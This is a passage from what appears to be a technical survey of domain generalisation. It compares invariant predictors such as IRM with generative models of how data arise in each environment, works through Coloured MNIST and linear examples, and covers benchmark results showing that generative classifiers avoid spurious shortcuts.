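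A variation on Coloured MNIST shows the reasoning. Suppose several models follow colour on a share q of the images and the digit on the rest. Their training accuracy is 75% + 10q, in percentage points, because colour is right 85% of the time and the digit 75%. Their test accuracy depends on how often colour matches the label in the new environment:

| Colour matches label in test | Test accuracy, digit only (q = 0) | Test accuracy, half and half (q = ½) | Test accuracy, colour only (q = 1) |
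|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

Colour is a spurious feature in every row. In the first row, however, the models that use colour most are the most accurate in both training and test. Models that rely on colour do worse in the test only when colour becomes less reliable than the digit. This could also explain why anticausal columns helped in Nastl and Hardt's tasks. In synthetic experiments, they too found that causal features did best only when the shift was strong.

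Accuracy on the line is an imperfect test, though, because the same shift can pass or fail it depending on label noise and how long training lasts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used a test set in which colour was merely less predictive than in training. Training and test accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. Stopping training before the networks memorised the wrong labels restored the positive relation.

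The pattern can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched popular benchmarks for groups of test examples on which higher training accuracy did not bring higher test accuracy. They found such groups and report that the examples within each group are related in meaning. This matters because a search through enough examples might turn up some exceptions by chance. If the groups are real, a benchmark can contain harmful shortcuts that its average score does not reveal.

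The criticism of the benchmarks is convincing for most of DomainBed, but IRM would not necessarily perform well on better ones. Its clearest successes come from data in which researchers reversed the spurious correlation themselves, and on Coloured MNIST and most of the text tasks they also used the reversed data to choose λ. The tabular results suggest another problem that a harder benchmark would not remove. If hidden causes shift between environments, there may be no useful invariant predictor.

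Pretrained models make it harder to build a fair test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that the usual definition of the problem does not specify whether pretrained weights are allowed, although they may already contain information about the test environment. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) that when models are trained on much of the web, the training data may include the styles that the test is supposed to hold back. A high score on sketches then might not mean that the model can handle an unfamiliar style.

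A better test would use naturally occurring environments, a shortcut that becomes harmful in the new environment, and model settings chosen before anyone sees that environment's labels. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical tasks where earlier research gives some reason to expect causal methods to help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical record system.

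## Modelling how the data arise in each environment, 2018 to 2026

An invariant predictor applies one rule everywhere and discards any feature whose relation to the target changes. But such a feature can still be useful if we can find out how it behaves in the new environment. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the illness was more common in one than in the other, and the share of patients with a fever revealed how common it was without a single diagnosis. Generative methods extend this idea:

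1. Write the joint distribution of inputs and target in each environment as a product of mechanisms, some fixed and some free to vary.
2. Fit them all to the training data, sharing the fixed mechanisms between environments and giving each environment its own version of the others.
3. In a new environment, keep the fixed mechanisms, estimate the varying ones from whatever data are available there, and predict the target with Bayes' rule.

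### Coloured MNIST as two bits

Coloured MNIST shows what this can gain. Let D be the digit class, Y the label and C the colour, each coded as −1 or 1, with both values equally common. The way the dataset was built gives

p_e(D, Y, C) = p(D) p(Y|D) p_e(C|Y)

Only the last factor depends on the environment e. The digit matches the label in 75% of cases in every environment. The colour matches it in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

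A generative model does not help if it ignores the environments. In the pooled training data, colour matches the label 85% of the time, which gives odds of about 5.7 to 1 for the label it indicates. The digit gives odds of only 3 to 1. When the two disagree, the label indicated by colour is more probable under Bayes' rule, so even a generative classifier that fits the pooled data perfectly scores 10% in the test.

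Now give each environment its own colour parameter. The average of the product DY is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in every environment. Since digit and colour are independent given the label, the average of DC is 0.5 times the average of CY:

| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches label | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Average of CY | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
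| Average of DC | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Accuracy, generative model of pooled data | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy, digit only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy, separate colour parameters | 80% | 90% | 90% |

The average of DC can be computed without labels. In the test environment it is −0.4, and dividing by 0.5 gives −0.8 for the average of CY, so colour matches the label only 10% of the time. Colour then favours the opposite label by 9 to 1, which outweighs the digit's 3 to 1 odds for the label it indicates. The model therefore predicts the opposite of the label that colour indicates and is right 90% of the time, 15 percentage points more than the best invariant predictor.

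This doesn't take much data. With 100 unlabelled images, the standard error of the average of DC is about 0.09. The model reverses colour whenever its estimate of this average is below −0.25, which happens about 95% of the time. Otherwise it usually follows the digit and scores 75%.

### What the 90% relies on

The result depends on a fixed link between digit and label. If the digit matches the label only 25% of the time in some new environment, while colour matches it 90% of the time, the average of DC is −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4, as before. The model again reverses colour, but now it is right in only 10% of cases. The digit-only rule is right in only 25%. No amount of unlabelled data could reveal the problem, because the digits and colours have the same joint distribution in both cases.

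Digit and colour must also be independent given the label. In an environment where the colour depends directly on the digit and matches it 30% of the time, the average of DC is again −0.4, but colour matches the label in 40% of cases. Reversing the colour gives 60% accuracy, while using the digit alone gives 75%.

Finally, the model needs unlabelled data from the new environment. If the only data available from it is the single image to classify, the prediction depends on what we assume about the colour parameter. If we know nothing about the new environment and treat every match rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, colour carries no information on average, so the model uses only the digit, as the invariant predictor does, and scores 75%. If we assume that the new environment resembles the training ones, the model follows colour and scores 10%.

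### Hidden causes of images and labels

Real images don't come with the digit class and colour as separate variables, so the learner has to recover *latent variables*, unobserved quantities such as shape and background that generate the pixels. Three related methods from 2020 and 2021 do this with *variational autoencoders*, which pair an encoder network that estimates the latent variables from an image with a decoder network that turns latent variables into an image.

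All three methods depart from two competing earlier views, that images cause labels and that labels cause images. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, use two interventions to argue that image and label must share hidden causes. Breaking a camera sensor changes the photograph but not the photographer's label, and distracting the photographer may change the label but not the photograph. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, treat the two earlier views as special cases. If either the image or the label records the hidden causes almost without error, it can stand in for them as the cause of the other.

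Write x for the image, y for the label, s for the latent causes of the label, such as an animal's shape, and v for the other latent variables, such as the background. The methods assume these graphs:

- Liu and colleagues: s and v generate x, and s alone generates y. The joint distribution p(s, v) is the only part that changes between environments.
- Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Causal Invariant Model*: the same, except that a hidden common cause explains why s and v are correlated. The environment can change this common cause and its influence on s and v.
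- Lu and colleagues: s generates y, and s and v together generate x. Here v may include effects of y, and the latent variables may influence one another in any way that avoids cycles. The environment may change anything except how x and y arise from their causes.

The first two graphs do not fit the original Coloured MNIST, although it was built as a test of invariance. They imply that the background gives no further information about the label once the shape is known, but in Coloured MNIST the colour helps predict which labels were flipped. Sun and colleagues therefore leave the 25% label flips out of their main experiment. Only the graph from Lu and colleagues covers the two-bit example.

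### Refitting the latent distribution

The method of Liu and colleagues, called CSG, comes closest to the recipe at the start of this section. It learns p(x|s, v), p(y|s) and p(s, v) from a single training environment. For a new environment they offer two options:

- *CSG-ind* replaces p(s, v) with p(s)p(v). It treats shape and background as unrelated, which is a cautious guess when nothing is known about the new environment.
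- *CSG-DA* fits a new p(s, v) to unlabelled images from the new environment and keeps the two mechanisms fixed.

Liu and colleagues argue that it is safer to assume that the mechanisms generating the data are fixed across environments than to assume, as IRM does, that the feature extractor is. For example, a scrawled digit might be a 7 or a 1, and the better reading depends on how common each digit is in that environment. The same features can be right in every environment only if an image almost determines the latent variables that produced it.

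Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data cannot identify the invariant features without further assumptions. One environment can be enough here because the graph assumes that the background carries no extra information about the label. If the learned s included some of the background, the background's variation would make the estimate of the shape less precise and the label harder to predict, so the model would fit the training data less well.

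To turn this into a theorem, Liu and colleagues assume that

- the image is a one-to-one function of s and v plus independent noise,
- different values of s give different distributions of y,
- log p(s, v) has bounded derivatives up to second order, so neither variable can determine the other, and
- the noise in the image is either very small or of a suitable type, such as Gaussian.

Under these conditions, if a model reproduces p(x, y) exactly, its s contains the same information as the true s and none about v. If CSG-DA also reproduces the distribution of images in the new environment, it makes the best possible predictions there. The third condition excludes hopeless cases, such as a dataset in which every desk is in an office and every bed is in a bedroom.

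They tested the method on images of the digits 0 and 1. In training, they shifted the 0s about five pixels to the left and the 1s about five pixels to the right, so position strongly predicted the digit. One test set had no shifts, and the other had random shifts unrelated to the digit. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DANN is a domain adaptation method designed to learn features that have the same distribution in the training and test data.

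| Method | Uses unlabelled test images? | No shift | Random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 42.9 | 47.8 |
| CSG | No | 81.4 | 61.7 |
| CSG-ind | No | 82.6 | 62.3 |
| DANN | Yes | 40.9 | 46.2 |
| CSG-DA | Yes | 97.6 | 72.0 |

Unlabelled test images raised CSG's accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points but did not help DANN, which did slightly worse than ordinary training. Liu and colleagues chose their settings using validation data from the training environment, unlike most tests of IRM on Coloured MNIST. However, the task is easy for a latent model because it has two digits and one obvious nuisance variable. CSG beat ordinary training by less on standard photo datasets.

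### Identifying latent causes from several environments

Sun and colleagues instead use differences between environments to separate s from v. In their example, one photographer tends to go out on sunny mornings and finds dogs on grass, while another goes out on snowy evenings and finds cats in the snow. To predict the label of a new image, their method, LaCIM, searches for the values of s and v that best explain the image, with a penalty on large values, and then applies p(y|s). It therefore needs no batch of unlabelled images, but it also learns nothing about the new environment.

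They prove that the learned latent variables match the true ones up to reordering and a separate transformation of each variable. The result requires additive noise, one-to-one mechanisms and latent variables from the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. The environments must also differ enough. If the hidden common cause has R possible values, there must be at least R environments. The number of environments times R must also exceed the number of parameters describing the variation in s, and likewise for v.

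On synthetic data, the average correlation between the learned and true s was 0.71 when the researchers pooled the environments and 0.84 with either three or five separate environments. For v, it was 0.41 with pooling, 0.63 with three environments and 0.71 with five. The total amount of data was the same for three and five environments, so the extra diversity probably explains the further improvement for v.

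The gains on images were small. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Coloured MNIST without label flips, for cats and dogs photographed in different settings, and for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease and milder impairment from brain scans. The joint latent model is the same kind of autoencoder but does not separate s from v.

| Method | Coloured MNIST, no flips | Cats and dogs, 14 environments | Brain scans, environments by age |
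|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.9 | 59.3 | 62.1 |
| IRM | 92.9 | 62.8 | 62.2 |
| Joint latent model | 93.6 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| LaCIM | 96.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 |

Separating s from v added one to three points. Sun and colleagues also pasted animals from some photographs into the scenes of others, which breaks the link between animal and background. On 120 such images, LaCIM scored 55% and IRM 50%. The standard error is about 4.5 points, so this result does not show that LaCIM does better than guessing.

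Lu and colleagues allow more complicated relations between the latent variables. Their method, iCaRL, has three phases:

1. Fit an autoencoder in which the distribution of the latent variables depends on the label and the environment. A neural network inside this distribution captures dependence between the latent variables.
2. Test every pair of latent variables to find the causes of the label. Two causes become more dependent once we know their common effect. For example, if an alarm has gone off and there is no fire, a burglary becomes more likely.
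3. Train a classifier on the causes alone. For a new image, estimate the latent variables as LaCIM does and apply this classifier.

iCaRL uses a generative model, but its final predictor is invariant because phase 3 discards the effects of the label. Its accuracy on the original Coloured MNIST therefore cannot exceed 75%. Lu and colleagues report a test accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 62.8% for IRM and 71.4% for ordinary training on greyscale images. On a version with images of clothing, iCaRL reached 73.6% and IRM 55.3%. On VLCS, one of the photograph collections in DomainBed, iCaRL reached 81.8%, compared with 77.4% for ERM and 78.4% for LaCIM.

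### Do the experiments meet the conditions?

The identifiability theorem of Lu and colleagues needs more variety than Coloured MNIST offers. If k statistics describe the latent distribution, with at least two for each latent variable, the theorem requires k + 1 combinations of label and environment in which that distribution differs enough. Lu and colleagues used ten latent variables, so k is at least 20 and the theorem requires at least 21 combinations. Coloured MNIST has only four, from two labels and two training environments, so the theorem cannot explain the good result on that dataset.

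The theorem of Sun and colleagues has the same problem. With two environments, as in their experiments on Coloured MNIST and brain scans, the hidden common cause can have at most two values. Multiplying the two numbers gives four, which allows at most three parameters each for s and v. A Gaussian variable whose mean and variance both change uses two parameters, so the theorem covers only one such variable in s and one in v.

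However, another experiment by Lu and colleagues shows that identifiability does matter. They made the target an exact copy of its cause, X1, then passed X1 and an effect of the target, X2, through a random neural network with ten outputs. The noise in X2 had standard deviations of 0.2 and 2 in the training environments and 100 in the test environment.

| Method | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
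| ERM | 0.06 | 221 |
| IRM | 0.08 | 150 |
| iCaRL with an ordinary autoencoder | 0.26 | 1,175 |
| iCaRL | 0.29 | 28 |

The ordinary autoencoder, which has no identifiability guarantee, fitted the training data slightly better than the identifiable one, but its test error was about forty times as large. Its latent variables mixed cause and effect, so phase 2 usually classed all or none of them as causes.

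iCaRL's success was also limited. Every method in the table, including iCaRL, did far worse in the test than always predicting zero, which would have had an error of about 1 because the target has a variance of 1. When the researchers left X1 and X2 unmixed or mixed them linearly, ERM and IRM had test errors of zero, while iCaRL had an error of about 1, no better than always predicting zero.

### A hidden confounder in a linear model

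For tables of numbers, the varying part can be much simpler. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Generative Invariance*, model a target that shares a hidden cause with its inputs:

Y = βᵀX + ε, with Cov(X, ε) = K

The graph has an arrow from X to Y, a hidden variable that affects both, and an environment variable that affects only X. The coefficients β and the covariance K are the same in every environment, while the distribution of X may shift in any way that leaves K unchanged. If everything is Gaussian, the best prediction in a new environment is

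βᵀx + KᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the inputs there. Both can be estimated without labels.

This solves the earlier example, in which a hidden variable U with variance 1 contributed to both X1 and Y. IRM rejects X1 there because its best coefficient is 1.5 in one environment and 1.25 in the other. In the new model, the best coefficient is β + K divided by the variance of X1. That variance is 2 in the first environment and 4 in the second, so β + K/2 = 1.5 and β + K/4 = 1.25, which gives β = 1 and K = 1. If the variance of X1 is 10 in a new environment, the best coefficient is 1.1. Using 1.5 there would raise the squared error by 1.6, and using the causal coefficient, 1, would raise it by 0.1.

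García Meixide and Ríos Insua estimate β from the averages instead. The noise ε averages zero in every environment, so the average of Y is βᵀ times the average of X. This determines β if the vectors of input averages span the input space, which requires at least as many environments as inputs, counting the intercept. The covariance of X with the residuals then gives K. This estimator would fail in the example with U because every variable there averages zero, even though β could be found from the variances.

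They used data from a trial of blood-pressure treatment at 102 American sites to predict a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, blood pressure and body mass index. With these three inputs and an intercept, the method requires at least four sites. They trained on 19 sites and tested on the ten others with the most unusual patients. The median squared error over the test sites was 32.43, compared with 36.05 for least squares on the pooled data and 34.49 for the best setting of DRIG, a robust regression method with a tuning parameter like anchor regression's.

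A 10% improvement over least squares is useful but not conclusive. The new method averaged the predictions of 50 models, each fitted to four sites, and averaging alone can reduce errors. The target was also the output of a standard risk formula rather than a record of who fell ill.

The assumption that K is fixed plays the same role as the assumption that the digit-label link is fixed. If U influenced X1 twice as strongly in a new environment, K would be 2. With noise of variance 1, X1 would have a variance of 5, and the model would use a coefficient of 1.2 instead of the correct 1.4. Unlabelled data would again not reveal the error.

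### Data without labels

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, Norman and Meir (2025) remove the target. In their graph, two independent latent variables, Z_inv and Z_e, generate the image. Z_inv has the same distribution in every environment, while the distribution of Z_e depends on the environment.

In the variational invariant autoencoder, all environments share one decoder and one encoder for Z_inv, while each training environment has its own encoder for Z_e. Z_inv has a standard Gaussian distribution, and Z_e has a Gaussian distribution with a different mean in each environment. The encoder for Z_inv also receives Z_e, because two independent causes become dependent once we know their common effect, the image.

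These choices build the separation into the model, but the data still cannot determine the individual coordinates of Z_inv. A standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so the decoder could undo any rotation of Z_inv and generate exactly the same images.

In one experiment, the training digits were red in one environment and green in the other. In a second experiment, a white square appeared in the top left or bottom right corner. When Norman and Meir held Z_inv fixed and drew Z_e from each environment's distribution, the generated images kept the same digit while the colour or the square's position changed.

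Both datasets suit the method, because the digits were equally distributed in both environments and the colour gave no information about them. "Invariant" here means that a feature has the same distribution in every environment, which is the older criterion from domain adaptation. If a disease is more common in one hospital than another, its signs would therefore count as part of the environment.

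Norman and Meir also propose a linear method for Gaussian data, which looks for a weighted sum of the inputs with the same variance in two environments. They require the difference between the two covariance matrices to map the weights to zero, which is a stricter condition than equal variance. For example, suppose two independent inputs have variances of 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in the other. Their sum has a variance of 3 in both, but the method would not find it.

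### Generating outcomes under an intervention

In June 2026, Kim, Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to *counterfactual generation*, which means simulating what would happen under an action that nobody took. Their paper, *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, gives the example of medical images under a different dose of a drug. If most of the training images come from young patients who respond well, an ordinary generator will make the drug look effective for everyone.

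The data consist of background variables X, an action A, an outcome Y and an environment E. The background variables influence both the action and the outcome, and the action influences the outcome. Kim and colleagues assume that there are features S(X) and T(A) such that the outcome under an action does not depend on the environment once these features are known. This is the condition for an invariant feature, applied to a whole distribution of images instead of a label. Their method, ADIGen, trains the generator with the loss

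α(ℓ − ζ) + ζ + λ × (invariance penalty)

Here ℓ is the generator's loss on the observed outcome, and ζ is its average loss on outcomes simulated by an auxiliary model. The weight α makes the observed cases representative of the action of interest. If the auxiliary model is right, ℓ − ζ averages zero. If the weights are right, the two terms with ζ cancel on average. An error in only one of them therefore doesn't bias the estimated loss.

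This carries over to their error bound, which contains the product of the squared errors of the weights and the auxiliary model. If these squared errors are 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.02, whereas without the weights the bound would contain 0.2. The bound also has a term for the invariance penalty and one for the lowest error the generator could achieve.

The guarantee applies to the average loss over environments, so a rare environment could still have a large error. The method assumes that S and T exist, as in IRM. The product form protects against poor estimates of α and the auxiliary model, but not against a mechanism that changes between environments.

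### Deriving what carries over from a causal graph

All these methods start from an assumed graph. In the early 2010s, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim showed how to use such a graph to determine which results carry over to a new environment. Their *transportability* analysis produces a *selection diagram* by adding a marker to the graph for each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two environments. We can then apply rules for reading independence from the graph to find out whether the quantity we want can be computed from the data available in both environments and, if so, by what formula.

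Suppose a trial in one city finds that a drug cures 60% of young patients and 30% of old ones. If 80% of the patients are young, the overall rate is 54%. In another city, only 30% are young. If the cities differ only in age, the marker points at age, and the analysis says to keep the rate for each age group and reweight:

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%

Now suppose the cities have the same mix of ages, and we know people's language test scores instead. Scores depend on age but are also lower in the second city because its schools are worse, so the marker now points at the scores. The scores have no effect on the cure, so the 54% carries over unchanged, and reweighting by them would introduce an error. In both cases a variable has a different distribution in the two cities, and only the graph shows whether to adjust for it.

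In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, the graph is D → Y → C (digit, label, colour), with a marker pointing at C. Given only the digit, the label does not depend on the marker, so p(Y|D) carries over to other environments. Given the colour as well, the label does depend on the marker, because the marker affects how the colour relates to the label, so p(Y|D, C) does not carry over. This analysis gives the same rule as IRM without comparing environments.

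Reaching 90% takes an additional step. Let r₁ and r₀ be the shares of images with C = 1 among those with Y = 1 and Y = −1 in the test environment. There, C = 1 in 30% of the images with D = 1 and in 70% of the others, so

0.75r₁ + 0.25r₀ = 0.3

0.25r₁ + 0.75r₀ = 0.7

The solution is r₁ = 0.1 and r₀ = 0.9. The equations can be solved only because the digit helps to predict the label. If each label occurred half the time in both digit classes, the left sides would be identical and the equations could not determine r₁ and r₀. A causal graph shows which links exist but not how strong they are, so it cannot guarantee a solution by itself.

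Sun and colleagues note that their model is compatible with selection diagrams. Their environment variable is the marker, with arrows to the latent variables and their common cause. But the analyst has to supply the graph, which is much harder for latent variables than for a table with columns such as age and dose. Transportability analysis can show that the available data do not determine the answer, whereas IRM always returns some predictor.

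### The two approaches compared

Modelling the whole input makes training harder and adds computation. An image has thousands of pixels and only one label, so Liu and colleagues had to reduce the weight of the image term in their objective to keep it from outweighing the label term. The extra computation comes mainly from additional optimisation and training rather than from larger networks. LaCIM and iCaRL both run a separate optimisation for every image they classify, and CSG-DA needs new training for every new environment. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, LaCIM had about a third more parameters than IRM for brain scans but fewer for Coloured MNIST.

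| | Invariant predictor | Model of how the data arise |
|---|---|---|
| What is assumed | Some features have the same relation to the target in every environment | Which mechanisms are fixed and which vary, and enough about their form to identify them |
| What is learned | One representation and one prediction rule | The fixed mechanisms, and a version of the varying ones for each environment |
| What is needed at test time | Only the input to classify | Unlabelled data from the new environment, or an assumption about the part that varies |
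| How wrong assumptions hurt | The rule keeps a spurious feature or loses a useful one | The model misjudges the new environment and can reverse a reliable feature, with no warning from unlabelled data |
| Cost | A penalty for each environment during training, and the choice of λ; prediction is as cheap as with ERM | A model of the whole input, and often refitting for each environment or a search for each image |
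| Best test accuracy on two-bit Coloured MNIST | 75% | 90% with unlabelled test data, 75% without |

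## Classifiers and language models trained by likelihood, 2023 to 2026

Giving each environment its own version of a mechanism requires environment labels, and even a perfect generative model of the pooled data fails on Coloured MNIST. But in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) found that generative classifiers trained on pooled data beat ordinary networks on five benchmarks with shifted test data. They fitted p(x|y) from scratch, without environment labels or information about the shortcuts.

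### Classifying with a generative model

For text, Li and colleagues used a small language model, which predicts each word from the words before it. They put a marker for the class y at the start of every training text. To classify a new text, they run the model once with each marker and add up the log-probabilities of the words:

log p(x|y) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, y)

If the total is −200 with the marker for "toxic" and −203 with the marker for "not toxic", and the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, that the text is toxic.

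For images, Li and colleagues used a *diffusion model*, a network trained to predict the noise in a corrupted image. They added random noise to the image, had the network predict that noise under each class, and chose the class with the smallest average error. This is slow because, with two classes and 100 noise samples for each, one image takes 200 passes through a network of 395 million parameters, whereas a ResNet-50 takes one pass through 26 million. They describe this amount of computation as impractically high at present. The text classifier needs only one pass per class.

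### Results on five benchmarks

Four of the five benchmarks contain images. Waterbirds has images of land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. The task in CelebA is to predict whether a person is blond, and very few of the blond people are men. Camelyon has tissue slides from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing, and FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years. The fifth benchmark, CivilComments, contains online comments, and the task is to predict whether each one is toxic.

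The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Ordinary" is accuracy on test data like the training data. "Shifted" is accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon. For the other datasets it is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. The column for the best specialised method gives the highest score of three methods designed to counter shortcuts. Two give extra weight to examples that are hard for a biased network, and the third balances the classes.

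| Benchmark | ERM, ordinary | Generative, ordinary | ERM, shifted | Best specialised method, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier has the highest shifted accuracy on all five benchmarks, but its lead varies greatly. On CelebA it is half a point ahead of the best specialised method. On CivilComments it gains about eight points of worst-group accuracy over ERM but loses almost eleven points of ordinary accuracy, and in many applications the gain would not justify the loss.

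Li and colleagues chose all settings by accuracy on ordinary validation data, so the shifted data did not influence the choice. This makes their results more convincing than IRM's on Coloured MNIST. However, they did not test IRM or any other invariance method, so the results don't show which approach is better. IRM's scores on WILDS come from different networks and training procedures, so they can't be fairly compared with these results.

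Training every model from scratch avoids differences in pretraining data, but most practitioners would fine-tune a pretrained model. In a preliminary check on CelebA, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. It did better than the networks trained from scratch but did not close most of the gap to the generative classifier.

### A training signal that does not fade

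Li and colleagues think that ordinary classifiers stop learning too early. Once a network can label most training examples from the background, those examples have almost no further effect on it. For a binary classifier that gives the correct label a probability of p, the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds has size 1 − p, which falls from 0.5 when the network is guessing to 0.01 when p reaches 0.99. The remaining errors come from the few examples whose background suggests the wrong label, and the network can memorise those.

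A generative classifier has to model the bird in a photograph as well as the background to reduce its loss, because it can't infer what the bird looks like from the background.

To test this account, Li and colleagues tracked the average size of the gradient during training on CivilComments. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient from examples that fit the shortcut soon vanished, while the gradient from the others started high and then decayed. In the generative classifier, both kinds of example had gradients of similar size, which rose slightly during training. This fits the account but supports it only weakly because, as Li and colleagues note, a generative model can always assign a single example a higher probability. Its gradients would therefore stay large whether or not it was learning anything useful about the label.

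A second experiment is more informative. They trained three versions of one language model on CivilComments, with the same architecture and number of parameters:

| What the model learns | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The label given the text, p(y\|x) | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| The text, then the label given the text, p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| The text given the label, p(x\|y) | 79.8 | 61.4 |

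The second version puts the class marker at the end of the text instead of the beginning. It also has to predict every word, so its training signal doesn't fade either, yet its worst-group accuracy is no better than the first version's. The benefit therefore appears only when the model has to relate every word to the label, not just predict every word.

Larger networks don't explain the results on images. Moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 did not help on Waterbirds or Camelyon, and on FMoW only the first step up in size helped. Another possible explanation is the pretrained encoder that compresses images for the diffusion model. Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset. This raised accuracy at the new Camelyon hospital from 90.8% to 93.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still almost twice ERM's accuracy,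 but the drop suggests that the encoder accounts for much of the largest gain in the benchmark table.

### The Gaussian case

Li and colleagues also studied a problem simple enough to analyse. The label y is −1 or 1, and there are three kinds of feature:

- The *core feature* is Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- The shortcut equals yB in 90% of cases and −yB in the rest, where B sets its size.
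- The remaining features, usually about a thousand, are Gaussian noise unrelated to the label.

The comparison was between two linear methods, *logistic regression* and *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA). Logistic regression fits p(y|x) directly. LDA is a generative classifier that fits a Gaussian to each class, with separate means and a shared covariance matrix, and then applies Bayes' rule.

With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone separates the classes almost perfectly. LDA and logistic regression had similar ordinary accuracy, but LDA did much better on cases where the shortcut was wrong. LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. Logistic regression also put more weight on the noise, which lets it fit the training examples that contradict the shortcut. Lopez-Paz's hypothesis about cows and grass describes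 the same pattern.

When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. This happens because LDA, given unlimited data, weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. In a typical case, the core feature contributes 2/σ² to the log-odds, which is 89 when σ = 0.15 but only 5.6 when σ = 0.6. The shortcut has class means of ±0.8B and a variance of 0.36B², so it contributes 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, whatever its size B.

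A shortcut that is right nine times out of ten should contribute log 9, or about 2.2. LDA doubles this because it treats a two-valued feature as Gaussian. The error is negligible next to 89 but large next to 5.6. The table gives the resulting accuracies in per cent for σ = 0.6 and unlimited data.

| Method | All cases | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 96.2 | 99.9 | 63.1 |
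| Logistic regression | 97.5 | 99.0 | 84.3 |
| Core feature only | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.2 |

So LDA's preference for features that vary little within a class helps only if the feature we want it to use is one of them. Li and colleagues suspect that this is often true of core features, but nothing guarantees it. For example, a watermark that one hospital prints on every slide would vary less than the appearance of a tumour.

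Li and colleagues also varied the size of the shortcut and the amount of noise, using 32 training examples. LDA tended to do better on both ordinary and shifted data when there was a lot of noise, and logistic regression tended to do better on both when there was little. In between, logistic regression often did better on ordinary data and LDA on shifted data. They assigned their five benchmarks to these regions only by looking at which classifier did better, so the regions describe the benchmark results but don't predict them.

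### A bias that more data removes

If a generative and a discriminative model both fit the pooled distribution perfectly, they make the same predictions on every input that can occur in it, because Bayes' rule turns a perfect p(x|y) into a perfect p(y|x). Any advantage of generative training therefore has to come from limited data, from approximations such as LDA's Gaussians, or from how the models extend to inputs that never occur in training.

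Waterbirds resembles the cow-on-the-beach problem, which ERM could solve with enough varied photographs. A generative classifier seems to need fewer examples to solve it. But in the opening regression and in Coloured MNIST, the spurious feature improves predictions even with unlimited training data, so a better generative model of the pooled data only learns to rely on that feature more exactly.

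Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, compared generative and discriminative classifiers on nine text datasets, also training from scratch, and varied the number of examples from 128 to the full dataset. With 12-layer networks, the generative models did better when data were scarce, but their advantage shrank as the data grew. Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan had described this trade-off in 2001 for two simple linear methods, where the generative one learns faster but the discriminative one ends with a lower error. The trade-off did not appear in the smallest networks, which had one layer. With few examples, all of these were close to guessing, and only the discriminative network kept improving as examples were added.

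Kasa and colleagues tested models on damaged texts, but not on shortcuts or new environments. A 12-layer generative model of the kind Li and colleagues used lost 10% of its score when 38% of the words were missing. The discriminative network lost that much only when 51% were missing, and a text diffusion model, which was the most robust, when 54% were. Robustness to shortcuts evidently doesn't imply robustness to other changes in the input.

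Large pretrained image generators give less encouraging results. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, turned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 into a classifier by measuring how well it predicts noise under different captions. They compared it with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that uses the same text encoder to match images with captions. The generative classifier lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP when they changed the backgrounds of photographs, and it was more easily misled when the largest object in a picture was not the relevant one.

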